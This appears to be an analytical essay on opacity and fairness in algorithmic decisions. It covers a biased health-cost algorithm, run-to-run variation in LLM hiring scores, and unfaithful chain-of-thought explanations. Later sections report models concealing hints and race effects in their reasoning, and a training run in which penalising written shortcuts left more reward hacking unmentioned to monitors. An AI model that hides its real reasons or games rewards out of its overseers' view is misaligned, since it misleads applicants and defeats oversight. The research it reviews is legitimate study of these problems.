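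In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that moral values need not settle every hard choice in machine learning. They argue that the choice between an accurate model and an interpretable one sometimes has a purely factual answer once developers specify what the model is for. The same is partly true of choosing a label. If a hospital has decided that places should go to the people with the most active illnesses, the third model does best on the last column of the table above, and no further moral judgment is necessary. But the hospital's decision was itself a moral one, and so is the decision to count chronic conditions equally, which gives an underactive thyroid the same importance as heart failure.

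### Is this only bad measurement?

The developer chose the label, the hospital had the medical records, and either could have run the researchers' test years earlier. One could therefore argue that nothing was inaccessible here. On this view, using cost to measure need was a careless mistake, and calling the problem "opacity" makes it sound more mysterious than it was.

The objection is right that the wrong done to Denise does not depend on anyone's ignorance. If the hospital read the study and kept using the same scores, the link would no longer be opaque, but she would be treated just as unfairly and the hospital would be more to blame. Link opacity can also occur without bad measurement, because even an excellent proxy is opaque in this sense if nobody has checked it.

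But people's ignorance explains why the unfairness lasted. The usual test of a model is whether it predicts its label on new cases, and this one passed. Its accuracy gave the hospital a reason not to look further, and Denise would have needed thousands of other patients' records to challenge the score. Opacity is relative to a person and a time, so the link could be opaque to Denise and her doctor even though the developer could have investigated it.

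Jensen (2026) makes a different objection in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, arguing that machine-learning models are well grounded in data, so their connection to the world is not really in doubt. In Jensen's view, people lack knowledge of the causes behind the patterns, a problem Jensen calls *mechanism uncertainty*. This term describes the pneumonia case better than Sullivan's does, because the asthma pattern was real and the danger came from not knowing that intensive care had produced it. It fits the cost algorithm less well, because Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was the wrong target, and largely repair the algorithm, without knowing why Black patients received less care. "Link opacity" usefully covers both kinds of ignorance, but they need different remedies. Comparison with a better measure exposed the problem in the cost algorithm, whereas the pneumonia case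 required knowledge of causes.

### Rules and newer systems in 2025 and 2026

Since May 2025, US rules have required health-care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This duty would cover the cost algorithm, which used age and sex. But the duty depends on a tool's inputs, and the algorithm's fault was that it predicted cost in place of need. A tool that used only past spending could have the same fault and fall outside the duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

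Since January 2025, another federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals what each predictive tool they supply outputs, what it is for and how they assessed its fairness. A hospital that saw the output listed as "predicted cost" and the purpose as "identifies patients with complex needs" might at least ask whether cost is a good measure of need. In December 2025 the US health department proposed abolishing this requirement.

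The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the choice of target. Developers of high-risk systems must document what a system is designed to optimise and what they assume their data measure. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public health care and triaging emergency patients. Legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027. None of these rules requires the test that exposed the cost algorithm, which was to take people with the same score and compare them on a separate measure of what the score is meant to represent.

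Cost prediction is still common. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, uses it to decide how much to pay private insurers for each member. Cost is a more natural target for that purpose, but if a group has received too little care in the past, the formula can set payments for its members too low.

A newer dispute is about nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care in places such as nursing homes after leaving hospital, by comparing them with earlier patients. In 2023 the families of former patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used the program to cut off payment too early. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions, and in February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. Some earlier patients may have left care when their insurance stopped paying rather than when they recovered. If so,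 the program, like the cost algorithm, would use the care people received as a measure of the care they needed. The lawsuit may not settle that question, because the remaining claims are mainly about whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to the people it insured.

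## The same input, different answers: variation between runs of a language model

The formula that passed over Denise would have predicted the same cost for her every time the hospital ran it, but a *language model*, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same request.

Suppose Marta applies for a job, and the employer has a language model score her CV against the job description. It gives her 68 out of 100, one point too low for the shortlist. She complains, and an independent expert obtains the model's weights, the software, her CV and the employer's instructions. The expert runs the model again and gets 71. Nobody has hidden anything, but the expert still can't tell Marta why the original run gave her 68. This is run opacity, the lack of what Creel calls run transparency.

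### Why identical requests get different answers

The most familiar cause is deliberate. A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It computes a number z for every token that could come next. The software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

T is a setting called the *temperature*. If the only candidates are "invite", with z = 2, and "reject", with z = 1, the software picks "invite" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. Employers can't always choose this setting. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models that accept only the default temperature when they reason before answering.

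Answers can vary even at a temperature of 0, and this begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. The common "double precision" format keeps about 16, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) leaves 1e20 unchanged. The order of the steps therefore affects the result:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the American AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The company's engineers also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is 0. A language model adds up a great many numbers for each token. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on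 that choice.

Rounding alone would not matter if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines found that, for language models, the order changes mostly because the number of requests changes. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but a model's calculations come out identical if the server handles the same requests again. A server processes several users' requests together to save time. When there are many, each processor can work through a whole sum. When there are few, the software splits a sum between processors that would otherwise be idle and adds the partial totals at the end. Marta's score can therefore depend on how busy the server was, though not on what the other users asked.

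The engineers tested this by setting the temperature to 0 and giving Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it was handling, all 1,000 answers were identical.

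The fix makes the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a similar fix works in another server program. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same request, while the new mode always produced the same one. Even with such a fix, a different processor or software version can change the answer.

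The expert might also be testing a different model from the one that scored Marta. Developers often let customers request a model by a general name that always leads to the newest version, so the model can change without the customer doing anything. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used such a name for Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text. The paper did not record which version answered in its main runs, but it did in a separate test on the same day, where all 2,250 requests went to one version, so the omission was probably harmless. An employer who notices the same gap a year after rejecting someone can no longer check which version was used.

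### How much the answers vary in decisions about people

The Feynman experiment shows that wording varies easily. But a biography can state the same facts in many ways, so the experiment does not show how often a decision would change.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured this variation in hiring. They had four models score 572 CVs from 11 occupations against job descriptions, seven times without changing anything. For each job, they averaged each CV's seven scores, took the five CVs with the highest averages, and counted how many of these were missing from the top five in a single run. They also checked the models against a separate set of CVs that people had labelled suitable or unsuitable.

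| Model | Share of the top five missing from a single run | Share of "fit" or "not fit" labels that changed | AUC for suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 5.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 1.7% | 0.64 |
| Jev | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.63 |
| Laya | 0% | 0% | 0.52 |

The two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, rarely gave different answers between runs about whether a CV was suitable at all. But a shortlist depends on small differences between good candidates, and the models' scores often tied at the cut-off. With Sol, about one of the five strongest candidates would typically have lost a place on the shortlist because of variation between runs.

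A model's results can be repeatable and still arbitrary. Laya, another model that chooses between fixed options, gave identical scores every time but was hardly better than chance at recognising suitable candidates. When the researchers added one line to a CV, such as a name, between 12 and 24 per cent of shortlisted candidates dropped out of Laya's top five.

Variation between runs can also hide discrimination. When the researchers added a name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin to CVs on Luna's shortlists, between 25 and 50 per cent of the CVs dropped off, depending on the detail added. But nearly 30 per cent dropped off when nothing had changed. Neither OpenAI model showed a statistically significant difference between groups in its scores, though so much noise could easily hide a small bias. An auditor who runs each CV only once could miss real discrimination or report discrimination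 that isn't there.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences when they used language models to rank households seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis. The models compared households two at a time, and the researchers combined the comparisons into a ranking from most to least vulnerable. They did this twice with each model. The correlation between a model's two rankings was 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

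These figures probably exaggerate the problem for newer systems. To keep the records private, the researchers used two small models they could run themselves. Each ranking also used a random 40 per cent or so of the possible pairs of households, so some of the difference between rankings came from comparing different pairs. In a separate test with public data, larger models mostly gave the same answer when asked about the same pair ten times. Still, a city that used one of the small models without repeating the ranking would not have known how much a family's place in the queue depended on chance.

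### When equally accurate models disagree

Suppose the employer removes all variation between runs, so that Marta gets 68 every time. Another model that is just as accurate might still have given her 71. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between equally accurate models *predictive multiplicity*. Two models that are each right about 90 applicants out of 100 may make the same ten mistakes and agree about everyone, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree about 20 people, so we can't tell from their accuracy alone how often they disagree.

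For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained networks to diagnose diseases from medical images. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Almost all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. But the share of images on which at least one copy disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2 per cent for one set of blood-cell images to 50 per cent for one set of breast ultrasounds. They suggest running several copies and sending a case to a doctor when the copies disagree. This catches arbitrary results but misses cases in which every copy makes the same mistake.

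Disagreement was less common in a study of prisoners in Catalonia, where officials have used a risk assessment called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternative scoring rules with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules chosen at random gave the same result for a person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70 per cent of people. Most of the remaining people were close to the cut-off. The results were this consistent even though the rules weighted the same facts quite differently.

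*AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found that three language models gave different final judgments on 39 per cent of résumés. Nobody had shown that the three were equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in accuracy.

A person who gets a bad result cannot tell whether a different model would have given a better one. The deployer usually can't tell either, because it has bought or trained only one model.

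### Unequal treatment and appeals that lead nowhere

Marta can object that nothing about her explains the result. She was the same person in both runs, and someone with an identical CV could have got the interview.

Recruiters are inconsistent too, and one might rate Marta's CV differently on Monday and on Friday. But an employer can easily find out how consistent a language model is, because the model can score the same CV again without the first score affecting the second. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues report, scoring all 572 CVs seven times with Luna costs about $3. Averaging the scores also reduces the variation. If the scores from single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Luna's scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so averaging 16 runs would reduce it to about 1, but would not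 remove errors that all the runs share.

An appeal is harder to fix. If a new run gives Marta 71, the employer can dismiss the score as luck. If it gives her 68, she learns only that 68 is a possible score. Glenn Rodríguez needed only the COMPAS formula to prove his case, because the formula gives the same result each time. Marta's expert has the whole model but can't prove hers, or rule out an ordinary fault such as a page of her CV failing to load. An employer acting in bad faith could also run the model repeatedly and report only a result that supports the rejection.

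Marta could still ask for a new review of the kind Walmsley recommends. The review may get her the interview, but it will not show what went wrong the first time or whether the same thing happened to other applicants.

### Is an arbitrary decision a wrong?

Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an employer or lender does not wrong an applicant merely by making an arbitrary decision. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, applicants have an interest in being able to plan, but they have a right to predictability only in special cases, such as when an employer has advertised its criteria and people have relied on them. If it means that no rule governs the decision, an algorithm's decisions are not arbitrary in this sense.

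They think the most plausible meaning is that the method serves the employer's aims badly, for example by rejecting people who would have been good at the job. But then Marta would be complaining that the employer has failed in a duty to her to pursue its own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would have such a duty. They give a similar answer to the demand to treat like cases alike. Two applicants are alike only in relation to some purpose, so a tool that treats two equally good applicants differently is just worse at serving the employer's purpose. Rejecting someone because of her race is wrong for a different reason, and remains wrong even if it is profitable.

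Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many organisations apply the same arbitrary rule. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is one in five. The expected number of wrongful rejections is two in both cases, but the shared model makes it far more likely that she is rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from so many opportunities needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule cannot provide one. Even a rule that serves employers' interests may not justify it.

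Using different models may not be enough to prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested models from ten organisations by having them choose between pairs of invented job applicants. It counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1 per cent of applicants would be excluded. The raw models excluded 5.6 per cent, and this rose to 17.3 per cent after *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

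Much of that increase seems to have come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what employers want. But the post-trained models also excluded older applicants more often than younger ones (20.1 per cent against 14.5 per cent), even though the researchers varied age independently of qualifications. The profiles were short, and real employers do not choose between two people at a time, so these percentages may not hold in actual hiring. They still support Creel and Hellman's warning that buying from different suppliers may not give applicants independent chances.

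Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness as a remedy. An employer could keep several equally good models and choose one at random for each decision, so that an applicant whom one model misjudges still has a chance elsewhere. On this view, variation between runs may even help Marta, because if ten employers use the same unstable model, she gets ten chances instead of one.

This reply is somewhat persuasive, but randomness helps only people who would get different results from different models or runs. In Catalonia, choosing a rule at random would have changed nothing for the nearly 70 per cent of people who got the same result under every rule. An applicant whom every model scores too low would still be rejected everywhere.

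Accidental variation is also a poor substitute for a lottery. In a fair lottery, the organisers announce the draw and everyone knows the odds. Marta's odds depended on how close she was to the cut-off and perhaps on how busy a server was, and nobody told her that chance was involved. If several candidates are too close to rank, the employer could say so and draw lots among them.

Creel and Hellman's argument about single decisions is limited to settings such as hiring and lending, where no law or policy specifies which criteria the decision-maker must use. It does not apply to a public agency that ranks homeless families by chance when its own policy is to help the most vulnerable first. For Lazar, treating like cases alike is part of what makes official power legitimate, so a family could have grounds to complain about even one arbitrary ranking. Creel and Hellman also make an exception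 for people who rely on announced criteria, which may cover applicants to an employer that says it chooses on merit.

Randomness seems especially out of place in punishment. Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike it, and propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43 per cent under the original scoring rules to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. Unlike a prison service, an employer with five interviews to offer cannot give everyone the benefit of the doubt in this way.

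### What a log can restore

To be able to answer Marta's complaint, an employer has to prepare before it rejects her. It can store her CV as the software received it, along with the instructions, the exact model version, the settings and the output. With these records, it could discover that a page was missing or that the model had scored someone else's CV.

To repeat the run exactly, the employer also needs the *seed* (the number from which the software generates its random draws), the same hardware and software, and a server that always adds numbers in the same order. An employer that rents access to a model over the internet usually controls few of these and depends on the developer to provide them.

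Even a perfect log is not enough to replay a run if the developer has withdrawn the model. If the model is still available, an exact replay gives Marta the same 68 but doesn't explain it, because the network is as complex as before. It also doesn't show how much her score depended on chance. For that, someone has to run the model many times with different seeds and show her the range of scores. Keeping every CV for years in case of a complaint also creates a privacy risk, since a leak would expose people who never complained.

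The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. It does not require runs to be exactly repeatable. None of the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply yet.

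## Explanations that leave out the real cause: language models screening job applicants

Marta's expert could not say why one run had given her 68 points. If an employer asked the language model to explain the score, it would write a fluent paragraph about her qualifications within seconds. That explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the score. In 2025, two researchers found that language models chose job applicants partly by race and gender but gave reasons that mentioned neither.

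### Where the written reasons come from

Language models do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. The software feeds each new token back into the model, so the model calculates its answer from both the original request and the steps. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

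A model's answer can depend on the reasoning steps it writes, as when it multiplies two long numbers and needs the partial results it has written down. But the answer can also depend on other parts of the text. When a model screening applicants writes "yes" or "no", the applicant's name is still part of its input, and the name can make "yes" more likely without the reasoning showing it. The name can also affect the reasoning itself, by making the model more likely to describe a weakness as minor. Every sentence of the reasoning may then be true, but a reader can't tell why the model wrote those sentences and not others.

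Training does little to prevent models from leaving the real cause out of their explanations. A reward for correct answers is the same whether or not the explanation includes where the answer came from. Models also learn to explain tasks from explanations that people wrote, which describe how people do them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal calculations estimated that the total was near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, but it is not what the trace showed. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models, which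 represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, much as moving a clock's hand eight hours on from 7 gives 3 without any carrying.

Written steps can look like ordinary working whether or not they are accurate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it worked from the square root of 64, as its written steps described. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, its written steps described using a calculator that it did not have. When a user suggested an answer to a similar problem, it worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

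### The same résumé under two names

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them matching applications under different names. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this test to language models. The researchers took 111 real résumés for jobs in information technology, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate.

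Every request included one of four instructions against discrimination. One was a short reminder of the law, and another ruled out both favouring and harming historically disadvantaged groups. In a simple setting, these instructions seemed to work, and the differences between groups were close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the models to accept only about the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. For one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Meta's page praises diversity, but removing those passages had little effect on the results.

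Three leading commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's description and asked for only a yes-or-no answer. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write a short chain of thought before answering, but returned when they were also told to be highly selective.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, and several models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

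Karvonen and Marks then checked the written explanations from the tests where a gap had appeared, both by searching for relevant words and by having a language model review the text. No explanation mentioned race or gender. Because the commercial models had been asked for only a sentence or two, the researchers also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its much longer trained reasoning. It recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often, and its decision changed with the name for 63 résumés. Its reasoning about those 63 did not mention race or gender either.

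One résumé belonged to an electrical engineer with about 20 years of mostly military experience. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model noted the military background and the untidy format, but described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview "despite some format issues". When the name was Todd Baker, the model listed the same strengths but rejected the candidate, citing the outdated format, the military background and the lack of experience at a modern technology company.

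The model might have given a different answer on a second run with the same name, so this pair alone does not prove that the name mattered. But random variation would change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, and these changes mostly favoured the same groups. The experiment therefore shows that race and gender affected the results overall, but not which of the 63 decisions they changed.

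The models in this study are also no longer current, and Ul Haq and colleagues found no clear bias of this kind in two newer OpenAI models. An employer cannot assume that a model on sale today has the bias Karvonen and Marks found, but cannot tell whether it does by reading the reasons the model gives.

### Finding the cause inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also found a way to reduce the bias without relying on anything the models wrote. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts with signs that a candidate was White, did the same for texts about Black candidates, and took the difference. After some rescaling, this gave them a direction, u, along which the model's representations of the two groups differ. They then moved every list to the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along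 that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far v lies along the direction u. If v·u averages 3 for White candidates and 7 for Black candidates, b is 5. The edit then sets this value to 5 for every candidate and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. The researchers made the same change for gender, at every layer and for every token.

In the four open models the researchers edited, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had derived the direction from a separate set of texts unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to a college's prestige or location.

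The edit also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In a realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates accepted by one model, Gemma-3 12B, from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap by bringing one group up to the other's level would raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient with everyone.

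The experiment found a cause that the models' explanations would not have revealed. However, the researchers examined the written explanations of commercial models and edited the internal representations of open ones, so nobody knows how the edit would have changed the explanations. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet can't make such an edit.

### How often models mention what influenced them

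In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested the problem more generally by giving reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. Whenever the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its chain of thought. It appeared 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that included it, so detail was not a sign of honesty.

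In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. These figures are approximate, because three methods of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

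A recruiter will often see only a model's final answer, not its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the chain of thought and the answer | 32.3% |
| In the chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
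| In neither | 11.8% |

An explanation can mention a hint without identifying it as the reason for the answer, so even the first row may include misleading explanations. But someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two-thirds of cases.

Some companies do not let customers read a model's chain of thought. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested nine models on 200 moral dilemmas. OpenAI returned GPT-5.4's reasoning in encrypted form, while Anthropic and Google supplied only summaries. For every model whose reasoning could be compared with its later justification, the main type of argument differed in at least 20 per cent of dilemmas. For instance, a model might reason from the consequences of an action and then defend its verdict by appealing to a rule. The justification is not necessarily false, since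 both arguments may be good, but its reader may be assessing an argument that the model did not start from.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that the type of task helps explain why models mentioned many of the hints but never mentioned race in hiring. A model may need to write down real steps to solve a hard problem, but it can produce a plausible case for or against almost any résumé. The instructions to ignore race and gender may also have contributed, because an accurate explanation would have shown that the model had not followed them.

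Written reasoning may become even less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Reasoning done that way might not appear in any text a reviewer could read.

### Training a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts

A developer who finds improper reasons in a model's chain of thought may be tempted to penalise the model for writing them. Google discovered by accident what can happen when, in one training run, its penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good mark without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the outcome in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*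 as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the words the model used, fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent at the end.

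If those signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them not mentioned in the model's reasoning, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them not mentioned. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts, although the total had risen. In a similar run where the penalty could not act on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end.

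Nobody has published the same experiment for hiring. But if a developer penalised every mention of race in a model's reasons, race might still affect the model's decisions, and the developer would have one less way to detect it.

### Why a false reason can be worse than none

Suppose the employer rejects Todd because of his name and sends him the model's explanation. If the employer had given no reason, Todd would realize he was missing one and could ask. Instead, he thinks he knows why he was rejected, so he may pay for a course in cloud computing or leave the military off his next application, and neither will help him.

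He may also appeal, arguing that his military networks were as modern as any company's. A recruiter would then check whether that was true. She might decide that the stated reason was fair and uphold the rejection. She would have reviewed the case conscientiously but never considered the name, because neither the explanation nor the appeal mentioned it. The fresh review that Walmsley recommends would work better if the recruiter had not read the model's explanation first.

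Explanations may have a larger effect on the employer's own checks. A manager who receives only "yes" or "no" for each applicant might think to count interviews by race and gender, because she has nothing else to go on. If she receives 200 sensible paragraphs about skills and experience, she may conclude that the model is judging people on merit, even though an unfair model can produce the same kind of paragraphs.

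Todd has a complaint even if a fair process would also have rejected him. By giving him a reason, the employer invites him to rely on it, without good grounds for believing it is true. This is closer to negligence than to lying, because the employer may sincerely believe the explanation, but ignorance has become a weaker excuse since researchers published these experiments. In Europe it may also be unlawful, because the ruling in CK's case requires a company to describe what it really did, and a model's own account does not establish that.

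An employer can test a stated reason before sending it. It can change the fact that the explanation cites, leave the rest of the résumé alone and run the model many times. The results might look like this invented example:

| Version of the résumé | Interviews recommended in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, under the name Todd Baker | 30 |
| The same, with a recent cloud project added | 33 |
| The original, under the name Tamika Williams | 52 |

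A difference of 3 could easily be chance, but a difference of 22 is very unlikely to be. The rejection therefore had much more to do with the name than with the missing cloud experience. This test can reveal only the influence of facts that someone thinks to change, and a fact that makes no difference alone may matter in combination with others. The employer still learns more from it than from asking the model for another explanation.

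### Fairwashing

A company can also produce a misleading explanation on purpose, even without a language model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues call this *fairwashing* in a 2019 paper of that name. They start with an unfair model that outsiders cannot inspect, then search by computer for simple rules that closely imitate its decisions but appear fairer. The company can then present one of those rules as the explanation.

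Suppose a program rejects every applicant over 50 and accepts everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 40 are over 50, and 36 of them have no recent professional certificate. Of the 60 younger applicants, 54 have one. The company announces that the program rejects people without a recent certificate. This rule matches the program's decision for 36 + 54 = 90 of the 100 applicants, so the company can truthfully call its description 90 per cent accurate.

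An auditor with all 100 decisions could show that the explanation is false. Among the 58 applicants with certificates, the program accepted all 54 younger ones and rejected all 4 older ones. But a rejected 55-year-old without a certificate knows only her own case, which fits the false explanation. This supports Rudin's warning about explanations added to a black box.

Better methods of explanation may not be enough if the company controls the model. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, explain a decision by altering the inputs in many small ways and recording how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues pointed out that these altered inputs often look unlike any real person, so a program can learn to recognise them. Using data that included ProPublica's COMPAS records, the researchers built models that discriminated against real people but used a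 harmless factor for the altered inputs, so the explanations pointed to the harmless factor.

Misleading explanations also work on people who know the subject. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people familiar with bail decisions different explanations of a model that relied on race and gender. Participants were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation omitted race and gender and instead named acceptable factors correlated with them.

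Fairwashing requires somebody who knows the truth and wants to hide it, so a court may find emails, instructions or an engineer willing to testify. With a language model, the same false impression can arise even if everyone at the company is honest. There may be nobody who is to blame for deceiving Todd or who could tell him the real reason.

### People also misreport their reasons

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues would ask whether a human recruiter is any more transparent. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), they argue that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from one another. We explain human decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and we don't expect a judge to describe what her brain cells were doing. They think explanations of the same practical kind should usually be enough for machines, and that a higher standard may deprive people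 of useful systems.

There is psychological evidence that people's explanations of their own choices can also leave out the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

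In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the rejected face had.

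*Constructed Criteria*, another 2005 study, closely resembles the case of Tamika and Todd. Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated. People rated street experience as more important for the job when the man had it, and did the same with education. They could favour the man each time and still believe they were judging on merit.

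These experiments refute any argument that assumes recruiters can reliably report why they chose someone, but they do not show that a false explanation from a machine is acceptable. Zerilli and colleagues object to demands for unusually *detailed* explanations, whereas Todd complains that the explanation he got was false, and he could make the same complaint about a recruiter's explanation.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, which may be enough for a human decision, is sometimes not enough for an algorithm's, for example in automated transport. A driver who goes through a stop sign may only need to say "I didn't see it", but if a driverless car does so, engineers have to know what in its design made it miss the sign, since every car with the same software may do it again. The same applies to hiring,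 because one model can screen applicants for thousands of employers, so its bias can affect far more people than one recruiter's prejudice.

Language models are also easier to test than people, because a model retains nothing from the last résumé it scored. This justifies asking more of their users, who have less excuse for passing on an unchecked explanation when the decision matters and the true reason is easy to find.

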